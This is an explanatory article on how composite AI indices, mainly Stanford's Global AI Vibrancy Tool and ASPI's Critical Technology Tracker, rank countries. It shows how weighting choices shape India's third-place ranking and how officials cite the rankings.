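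Where a country has no data for an indicator, Stanford uses the median of the other countries. India had data for 86% of the indicators in 2023, so about six of its 42 values were medians.

Four senior members of the Stanford team then gave every pillar and indicator a weight from 0 to 10, and Stanford used the median. The weights partly reflect data quality. For example, the four considered education relatively important but gave it a low weight because the data covered some countries poorly. A pillar's score is the weighted average of its indicators, and the final score is the weighted average of the pillars.

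An indicator's share of the final score is its weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's weight. In the 2024 edition, research and development has 28.6% of the total weight, and notable models have 12.9% of that pillar, so they make up 3.7% of the final score. AI patents make up 3.3%, GitHub projects and their stars together make up 6.1%, and social media posts about AI make up 5.7%. A country could therefore gain more from popular software or online discussion than from notable models.

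### How the same data can give opposite rankings

Suppose three countries, with populations of 1 billion, 100 million and 10 million, have the following totals. The scores on the 0–100 scale are in brackets.

| Country | AI workers | Influential papers | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 500,000 (100) | 400 (100) | 2 (0) |
| Medium | 230,000 (40) | 300 (50) | 8 (60) |
| Small | 50,000 (0) | 200 (0) | 12 (100) |

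The order of the countries depends on the weights, and on whether the index uses totals or figures per head:

| Method | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals, with weights of 50% for workers, 30% for papers and 20% for models | 80 | 47 | 20 |
| Totals, with weights of 20%, 20% and 60% | 40 | 54 | 60 |
| Figures per head, with the first set of weights | 0 | 25 | 100 |

Either change reverses the order completely, even though each country still has the same number of workers, papers and models. The first method suits readers who want to know where most AI workers live, the second suits those interested in who builds the leading models, and the third shows how common AI work is in each population.

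Real indices differ in the same way. China's Institute of Scientific and Technical Information publishes an AI innovation index with Peking University that covers 46 countries and 41 indicators. It put the United States 20 points ahead of China for 2024 and 18 points ahead for 2025, according to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), an article in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Stanford's index put the gap for 2024 at almost 42 points. Although both indices use a scale of about 100 points, China appears to be catching up quickly in the first and far behind in the second.

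### India's third place in Stanford's ranking

India ranked third for 2024 with a score of 21.59, behind the United States (78.60) and China (36.95) and ahead of South Korea (17.24), according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. India's score was much closer to South Korea's than to China's.

The table gives the weights from the 2024 edition. The entries for India combine what Fattorini and colleagues reported for 2023 with what Indian newspapers reported for 2024.

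| Pillar | Weight | Main indicators | India's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28.6% | Papers, citations, patents, models, GitHub | Third in journal papers (2023), second in GitHub projects (2023 and 2024) |
| Economy | 22.9% | Investment, new companies, hiring, skills | Second on a separate index of economic competitiveness (2024) |
| Infrastructure | 17.1% | Chip exports, supercomputers, internet speed | Far behind the top two (2024) |
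| Policy and governance | 11.4% | National strategy, laws, mentions in parliament | Fell five places (2024) |
| Responsible AI | 5.7% | Conference papers on the subject | Improved (2024) |
| Education | 5.7% | Degree courses in English | Now part of a talent pillar |
| Public opinion | 5.7% | Number and tone of social media posts | Second for number (2023) and tone (2024) |
| Diversity | 2.9% | Gender balance of AI talent on LinkedIn | Now part of a talent pillar |

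AI Spectrum India reported that the 2025 edition cut the number of scored indicators from 42 to 23 and merged education, workforce and diversity into one talent pillar. India ranked ahead of the United States on talent because of its AI skills and hiring figures, according to Free Press Journal (2026).

Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) reported that India rose from seventh place for 2023 to third for 2024. But Stanford's 2024 edition had ranked India fourth for 2023, with a score of 25.54. When Stanford recalculated that year by a new method, India moved down to seventh and Britain moved from third to sixth. India therefore rose four places by the new method, but only one place between the rankings published in November 2024 and November 2025. India's lower score in the newer edition isn't evidence of decline, because the two editions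 used different sets of indicators.

A questionable figure may have raised India's score in the older edition. Fattorini and colleagues ranked India first in the world for citations to AI conference papers in 2023. That rank would have earned a score of 100 on an indicator with 2.9% of the total weight, or 2.9 of India's 25.54 points. India was far behind the United States for the same year in Stanford's later data on all AI papers, so the conference data may have missed many American and Chinese papers.

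Newspapers attributed the rise to research and development, the economy and talent. Hiring probably played a large part. LinkedIn's measure of AI hiring growth in India was 16.8% in 2023 and about twice that in 2024, but it fell sharply in 2025. India is therefore likely to lose points on this indicator once Stanford adds the 2025 data. The 23 indicators have an average weight of about 4.3%, so a country that dropped from first to last on an indicator of average weight would lose about 4.3 points, which equals India's lead over South Korea.

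Stanford HAI planned to update the ranking by the end of 2026. In early December, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) was still the newest edition. The "2026" index that Free Press Journal described in February is the same edition.

### What the Australian tracker counts

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that works mainly on defence, publishes the other ranking that Indian officials often quote. Its Critical Technology Tracker uses only one indicator. For each technology, it ranks countries by their number of papers among the 10% most cited from the latest five years. ASPI treats the result as a sign of future capability, since a country can publish a great deal about a technology that it doesn't yet make.

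The number of technologies in which India is among the top five countries rose from 43 to 50 in a year, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), an article on ASPI's own site. These figures are counts, not ranks, so a higher number is better. The count rose again in the 2026 update, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*.

| Update | Years of papers | Technologies tracked | India in the top five | Share of technologies |
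|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2019–2023 | 64 | 43 | 67% |
| December 2025 | 2020–2024 | 74 | 50 | 68% |
| 2026 | 2021–2025 | 74 | 56 | 76% |

The rise from 43 to 50 came almost entirely from the ten technologies that ASPI added to its list. The rise from 50 to 56 is better evidence of progress, because the list stayed the same. Indian officials often give the 2024 number as 45. ASPI has since refreshed its data, which probably explains the difference.

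India ranked in the top five for only four technologies in 2003–2007, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. By 2026 it ranked second, ahead of the United States, in 16 technologies.

In the 2024 update India came third, behind the United States and China, in most of ASPI's AI categories, including machine learning, advanced data analytics, natural language processing, and AI algorithms and hardware accelerators. But a rank does not show how far apart the countries are. In the 2026 update China published more than three times as many highly cited papers on machine learning as the country in second place, so a country in third place had less than a third of China's total.

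India also does much better on ASPI's measure than at the leading AI conferences, because ASPI counts papers in the top 10%, which favours countries that publish a lot. India's high rankings in the tracker are due more to the number of its papers than to their typical influence.

### Rankings as proof of progress

Ministers from rival parties have claimed credit for India's rankings. When ASPI put India in the top five for 45 technologies, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the national minister for electronics and IT, called it a sign of progress "on the manufacturing front", according to narendramodi.in, the prime minister's website. The tracker counts papers, so it doesn't measure manufacturing. The Economic Survey used the same number as evidence of growing research expertise, according to ThePrint's *India among top 5 for expanding research in critical technologies* (2026). That is closer to what ASPI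 measures.

Priyank Kharge, the IT minister of Karnataka, which the opposition Congress party governs, said Stanford's ranking reflected progress in research, talent and responsible AI (Lokmat Times, *India jumps to No. 3 on Global AI Vibrancy Index*, 2025). The national IT ministry cites the same third place in Digital India's *Encouraged by the Government’s initiatives, the private sector is increasingly investing*. But the ranking cannot show that any government programme caused the rise. It uses data for 2024, when the IndiaAI Mission had only just begun spending.

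A government document published in February 2026 by PIB, the official press office, lists India's 33% AI hiring growth and its top-three place in the Stanford ranking as evidence of "Global Leadership in AI Capability". The ranking includes hiring growth as one of its indicators, so the two are not independent evidence.

Critics reply that India ranks high because it is big. The weights in Stanford's 2024 edition partly support them, since about 69% of the weight went to indicators that tend to be higher in larger countries, such as the number of papers, companies and supercomputers. In Stanford's per-head version for 2023, Luxembourg came first with 46.84, Singapore second with 43.72 and the United States third with 27.29. Fattorini and colleagues do not list India among the countries that did especially well on that version.

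But size alone can't explain India's third place. Brazil, Mexico and Russia each have more than 100 million people, and none was in Stanford's top ten for 2023. India also leads on some indicators that do not depend on size, including the skills people list on LinkedIn. It is the only lower-middle-income country so high in the ranking, according to NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* (2025). By Freeman's argument, the fairest comparison is with economies of similar total size, and India ranked above Japan, Germany and Britain in the 2025 edition.

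The World Intellectual Property Organization's Global Innovation Index adjusts most of its indicators for the size of the population or economy. India ranked 38th of 139 economies in 2025, up from 81st in 2015, according to Vision IAS's *Global Innovation Index (GII) 2025* (2025). The index covers innovation of every kind, so it does not measure AI research specifically. India's rise does suggest that it has improved for reasons other than size, even though 38th is much lower than third.

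### Questions a composite can and cannot answer

A composite index can show whether a country is active in many parts of AI, and its pillars show where the country is weak. India's third place is good evidence that it has a large and varied AI sector. The Sunday Guardian used this ranking to argue that India is "rich in code" but short of computing power. Comparisons over time are also useful if the index's makers keep the same indicators and recalculate earlier years, as Stanford did for 2023.

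A composite score cannot show whether a country is moving from AI labour to original research, because it adds the two together. Hiring and skills indicators mostly measure the supply of labour, while counts of notable models come closer to measuring research. If India hired many more engineers to adapt foreign models, its score could rise without any new research.

A simple average also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A country that scores 90, 90 and 0 for talent, papers and models has the same average, 60, as one that scores 60 on all three. But a country with no computing power cannot make up for it with more talent. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, reflects this limit better. It gives the first country 0 and the second 60. The United Nations began using a geometric mean for its Human Development Index in 2010, partly for this reason.

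Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* lets users change the weights of its indicators. Someone interested in original research could set social media, hiring and skills to zero and give more weight to models and citations. The result would still be an average, so it would be better to look at each of those indicators separately.
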